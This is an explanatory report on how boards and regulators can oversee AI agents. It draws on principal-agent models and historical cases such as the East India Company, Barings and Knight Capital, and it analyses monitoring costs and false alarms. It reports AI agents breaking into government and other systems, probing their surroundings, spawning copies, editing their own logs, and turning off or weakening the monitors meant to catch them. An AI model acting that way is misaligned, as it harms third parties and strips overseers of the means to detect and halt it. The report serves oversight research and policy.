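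The alternative to delegating to the agent is usually an intermediary, since a board wouldn't book containers itself. An engineer who sees data six hours old has an expected squared error of 1, so she does better than any agent that is more than one container off. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2000) finds an important role for such intermediaries, who limit the loss of control under delegation while still letting enough information through. The intermediary needs both fresh information and the authority to act on it. In a developer's company, the duty engineer has the information, but she has the authority only if the people above her have granted it beforehand.

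In Dessein's model, a principal who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates outright. A subordinate who fears a veto bends the proposal towards what the principal will accept, so some of his knowledge goes unused. The exception is when their aims are in extreme conflict. For ordinary decisions, such as how many containers to book, this suggests that an AI agent shouldn't have to ask permission at every step. But an agent that breaks into other people's systems is in extreme conflict with its principal, so the result doesn't undermine the case for keeping the power to halt it.

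The container model also leaves out mistakes that head office can't undo. In the model, three containers too many is as bad as three too few, and neither error carries over into the next week. If a mistake is permanent or hurts someone outside the company, that harm has to be added to the comparison separately.

### How much harm comes before a halt

For actions that nobody should take at all, the relevant quantity is how many of them the agent completes before someone stops it. If the agent works at a steady rate,

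harmful actions before a halt = rate × (time to detect + time to report + time to decide + time to stop),

unless an automatic limit caps the total. The table applies this to two invented cases. In one, the freight agent starts moving other firms' bookings at 2 a.m. and the port's staff notice when they arrive at eight. It takes them an hour to reach the right person in California, where it is almost midnight. In the other, a developer's research agent copies restricted files from a foreign university. An engineer notices within days, but a committee that meets once a month has to approve the halt.

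| | Freight agent | Research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of harmful actions | 50 an hour | 10 a day |
| Time to detect | 6 hours | 3 days |
| Time to report | 1 hour | 6 days |
| Time to decide | 50 minutes | 30 days |
| Time to stop | 10 minutes | 1 day |
| Total delay | 8 hours | 40 days |
| Harmful actions before the halt | 400 | 400 |

Both agents take the same number of harmful actions, but the remedies differ. At the port, an alarm that cut detection time from six hours to one would prevent 250 of the 400 changed bookings, while eliminating the time spent on reporting, deciding and stopping would prevent only 100. For the research agent, instant detection would prevent only 30 of the 400 copied files, while letting the engineer halt the agent without asking anyone would prevent 360. The developer would gain little by spending heavily on better monitoring of the research agent, because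 the committee would still meet only once a month.

An hour saved is worth the same at any stage, so a company should start where it can save the most time for the least money and trouble. That is often the longest stage, but a long stage can be expensive to shorten. Changing who may press the stop button costs little in equipment, though it will cause some false alarms and anger some customers.

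Past a certain speed, none of these savings is enough. An agent that takes 1,000 harmful actions a minute takes 5,000 in five minutes, and few companies can find, wake and brief a manager in that time. In 2012, faulty software caused heavy losses at the trading firm Knight Capital in less than an hour. A cap can stop an agent even if everyone is asleep. If the freight agent can change at most 100 bookings a night without new approval, it stops after two hours.

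The rate may not stay constant either. Kolt notes that even an early AI agent, AutoGPT, could create further agents to help with its task. Under the common law of agency, a human agent may normally appoint others only with the principal's consent, or in an emergency when the principal can't be reached. AI agents have no such restriction unless someone builds it in. An agent that starts nine copies of itself can multiply the rate by ten before anyone notices the first one.

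The formula is also of little use for short intrusions that have already ended. The agent in the Medicare portal finished in about an hour, so a warning the next morning could only have helped against OpenAI's other agents. A developer that runs thousands of similar agents should therefore apply the formula to all of them together and treat the halt as the moment when it fixes the fault they share.

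### Patrols and alarms

In both invented cases the delay began with detection, which overseers can approach in two general ways. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), a study of how the American Congress watches government agencies, named them "police patrols" and "fire alarms". According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, patrols are centralised, active and direct. Members of Congress read documents, commission studies, send observers and hold hearings, all of which takes a lot of resources. With fire alarms, Congress sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups watch the agencies for it. It can then wait for complaints, which takes far fewer resources and draws its attention to problems that bother someone.

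Scholars disagree about whether legislatures can adequately oversee the officials to whom they delegate. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes two camps. One expects expert officials to mislead legislators systematically and concludes that delegation is the same as abdication. The other points to how much oversight legislatures do and assumes that it is enough. At least when overseers rely on the people harmed to raise the alarm, the answer depends on whether those people can tell that something has happened, know whom to contact and have a reason to report it.

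AI agents make each of those steps harder. The port operator may suspect a clerk, a software bug or a thief before it thinks of an AI system in California. Of the victims in the five 2026 incidents described above, only Hugging Face, a technology company under attack from about 700 agents, is known to have noticed. A quiet intrusion at a small organisation is about the worst case for an alarm system, because the organisation can't complain about an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

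Patrols and alarms miss different kinds of incidents. Suppose an inspector reads a random 2% of a developer's agent runs and recognises every harmful one she reads. If 100 of the runs are harmful, she has an 87% chance of finding at least one. If only one run is harmful, her chance is 2%. Random patrols are therefore good at finding common faults but will probably miss a single disaster, which an alarm may catch if the victim is alert. An overseer that relies only on patrols or only on alarms will miss a whole class of incidents.

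Patrols have also become easier since 1984. Congress could not read everything its agencies wrote, but software can search every stored log, as OpenAI's search for the Medicare intrusion showed. That search was a patrol, although an alarm from another victim prompted it. Such patrols are easy only for whoever holds the logs. A regulator in The Hague or Canberra still depends mostly on alarms, or on the developer's willingness to share what it finds.

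Adding overseers does not necessarily lead to more checking. Aghion and Tirole consider several equal partners who split the returns from a project. Each has less reason to check because the others share the benefit. Under common assumptions about the cost of effort, the group ends up less informed than a single owner would be. A board, a home regulator and a host regulator could each reasonably assume that one of the others is reading the logs, although they are not equal partners and their interests differ more than the partners' do.

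### Where the employee analogy breaks down

Companies usually manage a subordinate with different aims by changing what he gains or loses. They pay him for results, threaten to dismiss him and rely on his concern for his reputation. Kolt examines these methods and finds that each works badly on an AI agent.

Pay motivates only a subordinate who wants money, and an AI agent doesn't unless someone builds that in. Building it in would be self-defeating, because an agent that cared about its own funds would have a conflict of interest whenever it handled someone else's. Dismissal, which for an agent means being switched off, deters only a system that gives some weight to staying on, and such a system would also have a reason to resist shutdown. Shame and loss of reputation don't deter an agent that is indifferent to them.

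Kolt adds that the problem is often a lack of competence, which rewards and threats can't fix. An AI agent may do harm simply because its training did not prepare it for an unfamiliar situation. In the container model, random mistakes add to the losses from delegation just as bias does, so an overseer has to account for both.

This leaves the overseer with methods that don't depend on the agent's motives. It can withhold the permissions the agent would need to do certain things. It can halt the agent, which prevents further harm even if it deters nobody. It can use other software to monitor the agent, though Kolt warns that this software has its own weaknesses and that people may come to trust it too much. Pay, dismissal and reputation still influence the engineers and managers who set the agent up, as fines do their company.

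An agent that is unsure what its principal wants can also ask. Kolt compares this to the duty human agents have, in some circumstances, to seek clarification. Asking reduces the risk of a bad guess, but each question returns the decision to the principal, who takes time to answer, and an agent that asks about everything saves its principal very little work.

An obvious reply is that a developer doesn't need to motivate its agent because it can train it to pursue the right goals. Aghion and Tirole mention recruitment and training as ways to bring a subordinate's aims closer to the principal's, and no employer can reshape an employee as thoroughly as a developer can retrain a model. Kolt notes a related argument by the legal scholars Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, that AI companies care a great deal about their reputations and could perhaps train their agents to take reputation into account.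 If training worked perfectly, *b* would be close to zero and an overseer could delegate almost everything.

The reply is right that training can lower *b*, but it is hard to know by how much. Training rewards what developers can measure. If they leave out something they care about, the system will often push it to an extreme value, according to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Kolt quotes. OpenAI's investigation found signs that training may have rewarded some agents for probing their surroundings, which would have raised *b*. Tests give only partial reassurance, because AI systems can already deceive people and withhold information.

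Uncertainty about *b* increases the expected loss from delegation, because the expected value of *b*² is the square of the average bias plus the variance. Suppose testers put the average bias at 1, with a standard deviation of 3. The expected loss from delegation is then 1 + 9 = 10. With *s*² = 4 as before, an agent with a known bias of 1 does better than head office once head office's information is more than six hours old. An agent whose bias is this uncertain does better only after two and a half days.

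Rare failures matter even more. If an agent is off by 1 in 99 decisions out of 100 and by 60 in the other, its average squared error is about 37, and head office should decide for itself unless its information is more than nine days old. Yet a tester who watched 50 decisions would have a 60% chance of never seeing the large error. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Kolt quotes, warned in 1960 about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people can't step in before it is complete. He concluded that we had better be quite sure of the purpose we put into them, and 50 good decisions are far from enough to make us sure.

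Copying makes the problem larger, because a thousand copies of one model will tend to err in the same direction on the same night. With a thousand clerks, some of the errors will probably cancel out, since some clerks book too many containers and others too few.

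## How did earlier boards and governments control distant or fast agents?

For more than two centuries, directors in London ran businesses in Asia and North America by letter, through employees they might not see for years. This was a principal-agent problem, and the directors tried most of the obvious remedies. The telephone later made communication almost instant, but in 1995 the London bank Barings still collapsed because of trades in Singapore that its directors didn't know about. In 2012 the American firm Knight Capital lost control of trading software on its own servers while its staff watched.

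### The East India Company and its servants

Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Its ships sailed to trading posts where resident merchants, called factors, bought pepper, cotton and other goods for sale in London. The directors were often 6,000 miles and six to eight months' travel from these employees, according to Erikson and Bearman's *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (2006). Getting an answer to a question could therefore take 12 to 16 months, and years could pass before the company punished anyone for a reported offence.

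The directors also relied on their employees for most of what they knew about conditions in Asia. The factors wrote the market reports and the ships' officers carried them home. When a ship came back late with a poor cargo, the directors could not easily tell whether the market had been bad or the captain had been trading for himself.

Private trade, in which employees traded on their own account, was common throughout the company. Some factors "borrowed" company money for their own ventures or claimed tax privileges that belonged to the company. Officers smuggled home more goods than their cargo allowance permitted. Captains delayed their return from Asia to carry goods between ports for their own profit, in ships the company was leasing. The company owed the shipowners fees for late returns, and these probably consumed up to 36% of a sailing season's profits.

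The directors first tried oaths and bonds (sums that employees forfeited if they broke the rules). Edward Barlow, first mate of the *Delight* in 1682, had to swear not to deal in the company's goods and had to pledge hundreds of pounds. He wrote "let their own consciences be the judge" of how well people had kept the oath. He later became a captain and a private trader.

By 1680 the company had given up its own trade between Asian ports and left it to individuals. It saved money by no longer monitoring its employees, and it allowed ships' officers a good deal of cargo space for private goods on voyages between those ports. The concession helped fill badly paid jobs in which 15% to 20% of the men died each sailing season. It also gave captains a reason to stay in Asia longer than their orders allowed.

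Historians disagree about how well this arrangement worked. Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, concludes that private trade and dismissal made the company's contracts work, while salaries and bonds did little. The two probably depended on each other, because a factor who was making a fortune using the company's ships and privileges would lose that income if the directors dismissed him. A modest salary or bond mattered little by comparison. Casas-Arce and Hejeebu (2004), in *Job design and the benefits of private trade*, add that where reputation matters, giving employees discretion can strengthen their incentives and discourage less able people from applying.

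Erikson and Bearman think the company had weaker control over its captains. The directors constantly complained about late ships and offered bonuses for punctuality, but shipowners could sell a captaincy to anyone, and the company did not fully reform that system until the 1780s. Using records of 4,572 voyages, Erikson and Bearman argue that the captains' disobedience still helped the company in the long run, because their detours connected Asian markets that had been largely separate. They find no sign that the directors planned this. Hejeebu's conclusion is about the servants who traded on the company's behalf, so both accounts may be right about different employees.

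### Parliament's Acts of 1773 and 1784

By the 1760s the East India Company was also governing Bengal and collecting its taxes. For much of the century its London headquarters had as few as 35 staff, while its army in India numbered about 200,000 by 1803, according to William Dalrymple's New York Times essay of August 2026, reprinted in DT Next as *How the World's Most Powerful Company Was Dismantled*. A famine, made worse by the company's negligence, killed perhaps a fifth of Bengal's people. In 1772 the company ran out of money and asked for a bailout. The next year Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act.

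The Act put a governor-general and a council of four in charge of Bengal, with partial control over the company's other main settlements, Madras and Bombay. It created a royal court in Calcutta, barred the most senior officials from private trade and banned the company's servants from taking presents. The directors also had to show ministers the letters they received from India about revenue and about civil and military affairs.

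Ministers could now read the company's mail, but the Act gave them no power to change its orders. The council in Calcutta decided by majority, and the governor-general, Warren Hastings, had an extra vote only in a tie. Three councillors who arrived from England in 1774 outvoted him for about two years, until one of them died. In an emergency, Bombay and Madras could go to war without Calcutta's consent, and in 1775 Bombay joined a war over the Maratha leadership without asking Calcutta.

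Pitt's India Act of 1784 dealt with most of these faults. It set up a Board of Control in London of six senior politicians and officials, including a secretary of state and the Chancellor of the Exchequer. The Board could see the company's papers and rewrite the directors' orders on government, war and revenue. The directors kept control of trade and most appointments. The Act also cut the council to three, so the governor-general needed only one councillor's support. An amendment in 1786 let him overrule the council.

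The Board of Control had the information and authority that ministers had lacked, but its letters still took months to arrive. The 1784 Act condemned wars of conquest and barred the governor-general from starting a war without orders from London unless an enemy was attacking or preparing to attack. Dalrymple dates the conquest of the subcontinent from 1756 to 1803, so almost two decades of it came after the Act. A governor who wanted a war could usually find an enemy who seemed to be preparing to attack, and London would not receive his account until months later.

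Punishment was even slower. Hastings came home in 1785, but his trial before the House of Lords did not open until 1788. The politician Edmund Burke spent seven years prosecuting him and lost. Britain took over the company's Indian possessions only in 1858, after a major uprising and 85 years after the Regulating Act.

### The Hudson's Bay Company

The Hudson's Bay Company, which Charles II chartered in 1670 to trade for furs in what is now Canada, had a similar delay for a different reason. Ice closed the bay for most of the year, so the company's ships usually came once a summer. A factor who thought of a question after the ship had left had to wait about a year to send it and another year for the answer.

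Carlos and Nicholas (1990) argue in *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies* that the Hudson's Bay Company understood how such delays made its managers hard to control, and used employment contracts, control systems and a suitable social structure at its posts to limit the problem. They disagree with earlier historians, who argued that the delays made it impossible for a chartered company to control its managers. The company recruited many of its labourers from the Orkney Islands and trained boys as apprentices. It also paid salaries meant to make a senior job worth keeping.

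Each post sent letters, a daily journal and its accounts to London every year. The directors had set an official price in beaver skins for each kettle, blanket and gun, so their clerks could work out roughly how many furs a post should have collected for the goods it had used. The clerks could then compare that figure with the number of furs that arrived in London. A factor could make false entries in his journal, but he would have found it hard to explain a large shortage of furs. The company also searched its ships for furs that employees were bringing home for themselves.

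These checks had gaps. Factors routinely charged their Indigenous trading partners more than the official price, and the surplus left them some room to hide furs of their own. Even so, Carlos and Nicholas (1993), in *Managing the Manager*, fitted a principal-agent model to the company's records and concluded that the company controlled its managers.

Other scholars doubt this. Erikson and Bearman quote the economic historians Jones and Ville, who found "abundant evidence of persistent opportunism" in the histories of the chartered companies, including this one. Unger (2015), in *Employee Opportunism in Two Early Modern British Trading Companies*, compares that company with the East India Company and argues that neither had management tools that kept opportunism under control.

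The question is hard to settle from the surviving records, because successful smugglers leave little trace and a long list of offences may mean either that many employees cheated or that the company was good at catching them. The estimates by Carlos and Nicholas also depend on their model. It seems fair to conclude that the controls worked well enough to keep the company in business, which is a lower standard than keeping employees honest. Most overseas trading companies eventually failed, and Unger names their trouble with distant employees as one of the reasons.

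### Barings, 1992 to 1995

Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore for Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, hid losses from the bank's directors for more than two and a half years, even though they could telephone Singapore at any time.

Banks normally separate trading from settlement. One group makes the trades, and another confirms them with the exchange, pays for them and records the result, so a trader who loses money can't simply leave the loss out of the records. At Barings Futures Singapore, Leeson ran both. He put losing trades into an error account numbered 88888 and kept the account out of the reports that London used. According to those reports, he was making large profits from almost riskless trades on small price differences between exchanges in Singapore and Japan.

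The firm had several warnings. Internal auditors visited in the summer of 1994 and recommended that someone else take over settlement, but Leeson continued to run both trading and settlement. The Singapore exchange wrote to the firm with questions in January 1995. Exchanges also require deposits against possible losses, and London was sending Singapore far more money for these than Leeson's reported trades could explain. The payments were the best independent evidence London had, because Leeson could falsify his reports but not the money an exchange received.

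Barings had lost about £208 million by the end of 1994. By the time the bank failed, its losses had reached £827 million, according to the journal article *'The Old Lady and the Alchemist' or 'The Collapse of Barings'*. Acting on the missed warnings and halting the trading at New Year would therefore have prevented about three quarters of the losses. The Independent's *Bank's report on Barings to slate senior managers* similarly says that managers might have stopped the losses if they had paid attention to the signals, even though the sums they could see were a fraction of the real ones.

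Administrators took over Barings on 26 February 1995, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). The Board of Banking Supervision, a body under the Bank of England's governor, conducted the official inquiry and published its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) that July. Opening a House of Lords debate on the report, Lord Eatwell said the causes it identified included Leeson's concealed trading and "a total management failure at Barings" (Hansard, 1995).

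*The Old Lady and the Alchemist* criticises the Barings inquiry for being too lenient on the Bank of England. The Bank was formally responsible for supervising Barings worldwide. According to The Independent's *Barings report avoids central issue*, the regulator with real expertise in securities looked only at parts of the group's British business. Neither regulator knew everything the group was doing.

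### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Neither distance nor a dishonest employee caused the failure at Knight Capital, an American broker. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, describes the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The eight servers that ran it still held an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and never tested Power Peg again.

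In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked his work. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg, so when trading opened at 9.30 a.m. on 1 August, 212 customer orders started the old function on the eighth server. Without its counter, the function kept buying and selling after the orders were complete. Over about 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

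An internal system had begun emailing staff the error "Power Peg disabled" at about 8.01 a.m., nearly an hour and a half before the market opened. It sent 97 of these emails, but the firm hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. If anyone had understood the first one, the time to detect would have been zero, because the harmful trading hadn't started.

Senior staff noticed large positions building up as soon as the market opened. The account holding them had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to any system that could block an order. At the average pace of the next 45 minutes, the unwanted trades would have passed $2 million in under a second. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or sound an alarm, and its figures fell behind in heavy trading.

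The staff then tried to find the fault while the system was still running. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

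Knight's top management had some warning of the general problem. In October 2011 another trading desk had mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault without checking whether its other systems could also send bad orders. The following March its chief executive signed the annual certificate on the firm's trading controls. It stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the SEC's rule on brokers' market access, and he didn't notice that it did not certify that the controls complied. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under that rule, according to the SEC's press release (2013).

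### The controls that recur

Barings is the clearest case for separating duties, but Knight needed this too, since a second technician might have spotted the missed server. Likewise, an AI agent shouldn't approve its own permissions or keep the only record of what it did. A second agent built on the same model is a weaker check than a second person, because it may make the same mistake as the first.

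Independent records matter for the same reason. The Hudson's Bay Company's directors in London could count the furs they received, and Barings could have compared its payments with Leeson's reports. For an AI agent, the servers that carry out its commands can produce such a record. The agent's own summary is more like a factor's journal, because it is written by the party being overseen.

A limit set in advance works only if it is connected to something that can stop the activity, and Knight's was not. People also adjust their records to stay within limits. The East India Company owed extra fees for crews of more than 100, and the most common crew size in its records is 99. It sometimes recorded ships at 499 tons because a ship of more than 500 tons had to carry a chaplain. An AI agent limited to 100 changes a night might likewise bundle several changes into one, so whoever sets the limit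 has to define carefully what counts as a change.

Resident inspectors have a more mixed record. Someone on the spot sees things sooner and can act without waiting for a ship, but the councillors Parliament sent to Calcutta spent two years fighting the governor-general. The Dutch East India Company tried to control its people from a single Asian headquarters in Batavia, now Jakarta. According to Erikson and Bearman, the authorities there protected their existing income, missed the chance to trade directly with China and made Batavia a centre of corruption. An inspector inside an AI company could also come to share its interests, particularly if the company pays her or can end her access.

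### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The controls that Hejeebu credits with holding the East India Company together worked because its employees wanted to get rich and feared losing their posts. As Kolt argues, pay, dismissal and shame have little effect on an AI agent, so a developer can't copy the company's most effective controls.

A developer, however, can log every command that a hosted agent issues and halt every copy from one place. The East India Company couldn't see what its captains were doing off Sumatra or stop them once they had sailed. With a hosted agent, someone still has to read the log and decide to halt the agent. Knight's staff had 97 emails and control of their own servers, and OpenAI had the record of the Medicare intrusion for weeks before anyone there found it. If the weights have been downloaded, the developer can't log or halt the copies that others run.

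A disobedient captain travelled no faster than the ships that carried complaints about him, so he could make only a few extra voyages before London found out. Knight's software made about 1,500 trades a second. An AI agent can be as far from its board as the captain was and also act much faster than people can respond. Knight is therefore a better guide to how much time people have to respond, while the trading companies are a better guide to the problem of divided authority.

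The older controls also mostly protected the company from its own employees. According to Unger, the directors regarded secret private trade as the worst offence an employee could commit because it cut into their profits. People in Bengal had no comparable protection from the company itself. Parliament had heard about abuses there but passed the Regulating Act only once the company needed public money. An AI developer's board could likewise have excellent controls against losses to the company and still miss harm to a foreign hospital or port.

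Dalrymple compares large technology companies, rather than their agents, to the East India Company. He argues that these companies are acquiring the powers of states, as it did, and using their wealth to influence the governments that should restrain them. About 40% of members of Parliament owned shares in the East India Company, and today's biggest technology firms employ roughly one lobbyist for every two members of Congress. He concludes that states can still control corporations but that current governments lack the "political nerve" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Break Up Big Tech*, 2026).

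The historian Joshua Ehrlich had already objected to such comparisons in an interview, *Joshua Ehrlich on the East India Company, Big Tech* (Ehrlich and Venkat). He argues that the company was a "company-state", an early modern body distinct from a modern multinational. It taxed millions of people, ran courts and waged wars, whereas an AI developer remains subject to the courts and police of its home country. Some of Dalrymple's evidence supports this objection. He describes how the American government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military use.

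Ehrlich still sees a lesson in the company's critics, who had more success holding it to its public promises than denying that it could ever keep them. Australian officials could do the same with Anthropic's promise to report misaligned activity within days, by asking on what date Anthropic discovered each incident.

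## How can an overseer see what its AI agents are doing?

If Australian officials asked Anthropic when it discovered each incident, they would get the company's own answer. To check it, they would have to trace the information from the boardroom back to the server where the agent acted. At each step, a person or program decides what to pass on and leaves out most of the detail.

### From the agent's action to the outside authority

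When the freight agent moves another firm's booking, software on the developer's servers logs the command and the port system's reply. The log probably doesn't include whose booking it was or whether the agent had permission to move it. If the agent installs a program on another machine, that program's later actions may never appear in the log. The developer may also delete old logs to save storage or protect customers' privacy.

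A second program searches the log and flags what looks suspicious. In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora of Monash University lists four kinds of behaviour that current monitoring is particularly likely to miss. An agent may make slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic, use an authorised tool for a purpose nobody intended, or edit its own logs. Several agents may coordinate in a way visible only to someone watching the whole group.

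Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system* relays an Australian Broadcasting Corporation report that hundreds of agents spent almost a week trying different tactics to get data held by Australia's Institute of Health and Welfare. A program that examined each agent separately might have found only a few refused requests. Arora thinks a refusal followed by an attempt through another route should be enough to raise a flag. He also points out that a monitor is only as good as the limits it checks against, and that many companies never write down what their agents may do.

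A human reviewer then opens the flagged run. She may have only ten minutes for it and may not read Dutch, and if she recognises the problem, she still has to convince a manager that it matters. OpenAI has acknowledged that in late May one of its teams saw some forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. This was about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but it didn't lead the company to prevent the attack.

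By the time the freight case reaches the board, it may be a line on a slide that reads "one access incident, resolved". Directors can ask about the slide, but they don't know what the manager left out.

Outside authorities usually hear about an incident last, and the developer chooses when. Kwon had promised the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would now give notice even when it had only partial information. On 15 October Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, said that it contacts an organisation as soon as it is confident it has identified an incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* notes that he did not commit to a timeline. Lehane's version allows later notice than Kwon's, because a company can take weeks to become confident, as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach.

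OpenAI's published framework for reporting misbehaviour puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The reason is apparently that publishing a flaw before anyone has fixed it could help attackers. That is a good reason to delay telling the public, but not the owner of the flawed system. Even a prompt notice can be overlooked. Gallagher said that the Services Australia mailbox tended to attract hoaxes, so an email from California about a rogue AI may not have looked urgent.

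### Searching old logs

Retrospective review means searching stored logs for harmful actions after the event. OpenAI's search after the Hugging Face attack is the largest with public figures. Information Age reported in October that it covers about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) and uses around 7,000 dedicated GPUs, the chips that run AI models. OpenAI put the cost at more than US$500,000 a day. That is roughly $3 per GPU per hour, so the figure may be mostly for computing and include little for the people who check the results.

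OpenAI says that one person would need about 66 million years to read that much plain English text at 240 words a minute. Software therefore reads it first and flags material for humans to examine. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays The Guardian's reporting, says the company is looking for cases where models accessed and changed websites, or used passwords and other credentials. That is a sensible place to start after a series of break-ins, but the search might miss an agent that harmed someone in another way, for instance by emailing false information to a supplier.

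By late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. That number can include organisations that had no successful break-in, because the company says it prefers to notify when a possible security flaw comes to light, even if it's unclear whether the information was meant to be public. The company is working through the records month by month and expects to find more cases.

Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. That result is reassuring only if the search would have found such a case. Press accounts of Orr's testimony give no figure for how many real cases the search would miss, and his answer covered only Australian government systems. The two companies' reviews are also hard to compare, because one company measures its review in bytes and the other in transcripts.

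A late search has some advantages over a live one, because the reviewer can see how a run ended, compare it with thousands of others and use what she has learned from a recent incident. OpenAI knew much better what to look for in August than in June, but by August the Medicare agent's work had been over for about two months.

### Real-time monitoring and the New South Wales alert

Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's actions as they happen, so that the monitor can raise an alarm or halt the agent immediately. The monitor therefore has to judge a run before it is finished. An agent that has just been refused access may be about to give up or break in, and a monitor that waits to see which may act too late.

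OpenAI already had such a system before the incidents of 2026. Ellis (2026) reports in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* that the company had used one of its own models for five months to watch its internal coding agents. By March the monitor had examined tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest severity. The Medicare agent was looking up health statistics in an evaluation, so it may have been outside this monitor's coverage. A board told in spring that "we monitor our agents in real time" could easily have missed that limitation.

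Some monitors can also pause an agent. IT Brief New Zealand describes an OpenAI arrangement in which the user reviews the case after a pause and decides whether the model should continue. This works well if the agent has misunderstood the user, but less well in Rotterdam, where the user is a freight firm that wants its containers on the earlier ship and the harm falls on other firms.

OpenAI told ABC News that it discovered an agent's intrusion in New South Wales during its wider investigation, and the state's Premier's Department believes the intrusion took place in June (ABC News, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026). The agent had taken unpublished statistics on the history of fires from a parks service website. KBC's report of the Australian hearing credits OpenAI's new real-time alarms for its 48-hour notice of the intrusion, but the dates do not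 support that connection.

OpenAI learned of the intrusion on Tuesday 29 September, reviewed it for 48 hours and told the state on Thursday 1 October, between 93 and 122 days after the agent's action. The two days from discovery to notice should be compared with the 29 days OpenAI took to email Services Australia after writing up the Medicare breach, and by that measure the company has become much faster. But the case is no evidence that the live alarms work. Kwon may have described two separate improvements that a reporter joined together. *OpenAI admits Australian govt website breach response 'not good enough'* (Dar, 2026) credits the BBC for the testimony about alarms and doesn't connect it with New South Wales.

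### A billion runs, a hundred of them harmful

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful runs are rare. Suppose a developer's agents complete a billion runs, and 100 of them are harmful. The monitor catches 95% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest. It will flag 95 harmful runs and about 100,000 harmless ones, so about one alarm in 1,050 is real.

The developer can make the monitor stricter about what it flags, or pass every flag to a second program before a person sees it. The table uses invented numbers for both options. The stricter monitor catches 80% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.001% of harmless runs. The second program passes on 90% of the real alarms it receives and 1% of the false ones. A human reviewer spends ten minutes on each alarm.

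| | Harmful runs that reach a reviewer | False alarms | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 95 | 100,000 | 16,700 |
| Stricter monitor | 80 | 10,000 | 1,680 |
| Original monitor plus second program | about 86 | 1,000 | 180 |

If the billion runs take place in one month, the original monitor needs about 125 full-time reviewers. About 139 alarms would arrive each hour, so reviewing them live would require 23 reviewers on duty at all times. A reviewer who handles 48 alarms a day would see a real one roughly once a month. Reviewers would probably get used to pressing "dismiss" and miss some of the 95 real cases.

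The apparent benefit of the second program depends on the two programs making different mistakes, which copies of the same model may not do. OpenAI's coding monitor raised about 1,000 alerts over tens of millions of runs, a lower alarm rate than that of the original monitor in the example. This makes the work manageable, but the number of alerts doesn't measure how many harmful runs the monitor missed.

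Ghaffary (2026) reported in October, in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, that AI agents had in some cases weakened the monitoring meant to catch them. A monitor's 95% catch rate therefore means little if the agents can change its settings. A developer needs at least one other monitor, run by a different team on servers the agents can't reach. The developer should also treat a sudden fall in alarms as a possible fault in the monitoring.

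A board can't read 100,000 alarms, and the total would mislead it, because a rise may mean only that someone changed a setting. The number of confirmed cases and the time from action to discovery in each are more useful. Directors also need to know which agents nobody is monitoring and how old the oldest unread alarm is.

The number of missed cases is the hardest figure to give them. In the example, five harmful runs remain among nearly a billion that the monitor didn't flag. An auditor who read 10,000 of those at random would have a 0.005% chance of finding even one. Staff can instead plant harmful-looking runs and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 190 out of 200, the catch rate is about 95%, give or take three percentage points. The test also quickly shows whether the monitor has stopped working. However, the result covers only the kinds of harm the testers thought of. For example,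 nobody at OpenAI seems to have planned for agents taking over a German wiki.

### Checking the developer's own account

Outsiders uncovered the wiki episode without access to OpenAI's logs. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on a dormant site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They were able to rebuild deleted pages because the wiki's edit history was public. Outside researchers would have found nothing in a port's booking system, because its history isn't public.

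Affected organisations have their own logs, which the developer can't edit. According to Bot Mutiny, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, says that agents it believes were OpenAI's made unapproved edits and tried to exploit a note-taking tool it hosts. The foundation also says the agents' traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. A regulator could compare such logs with the developer's, as the Hudson's Bay Company's clerks compared furs with journals. But the organisation must keep good logs and check them, and it may miss an intruder, as Services Australia did.

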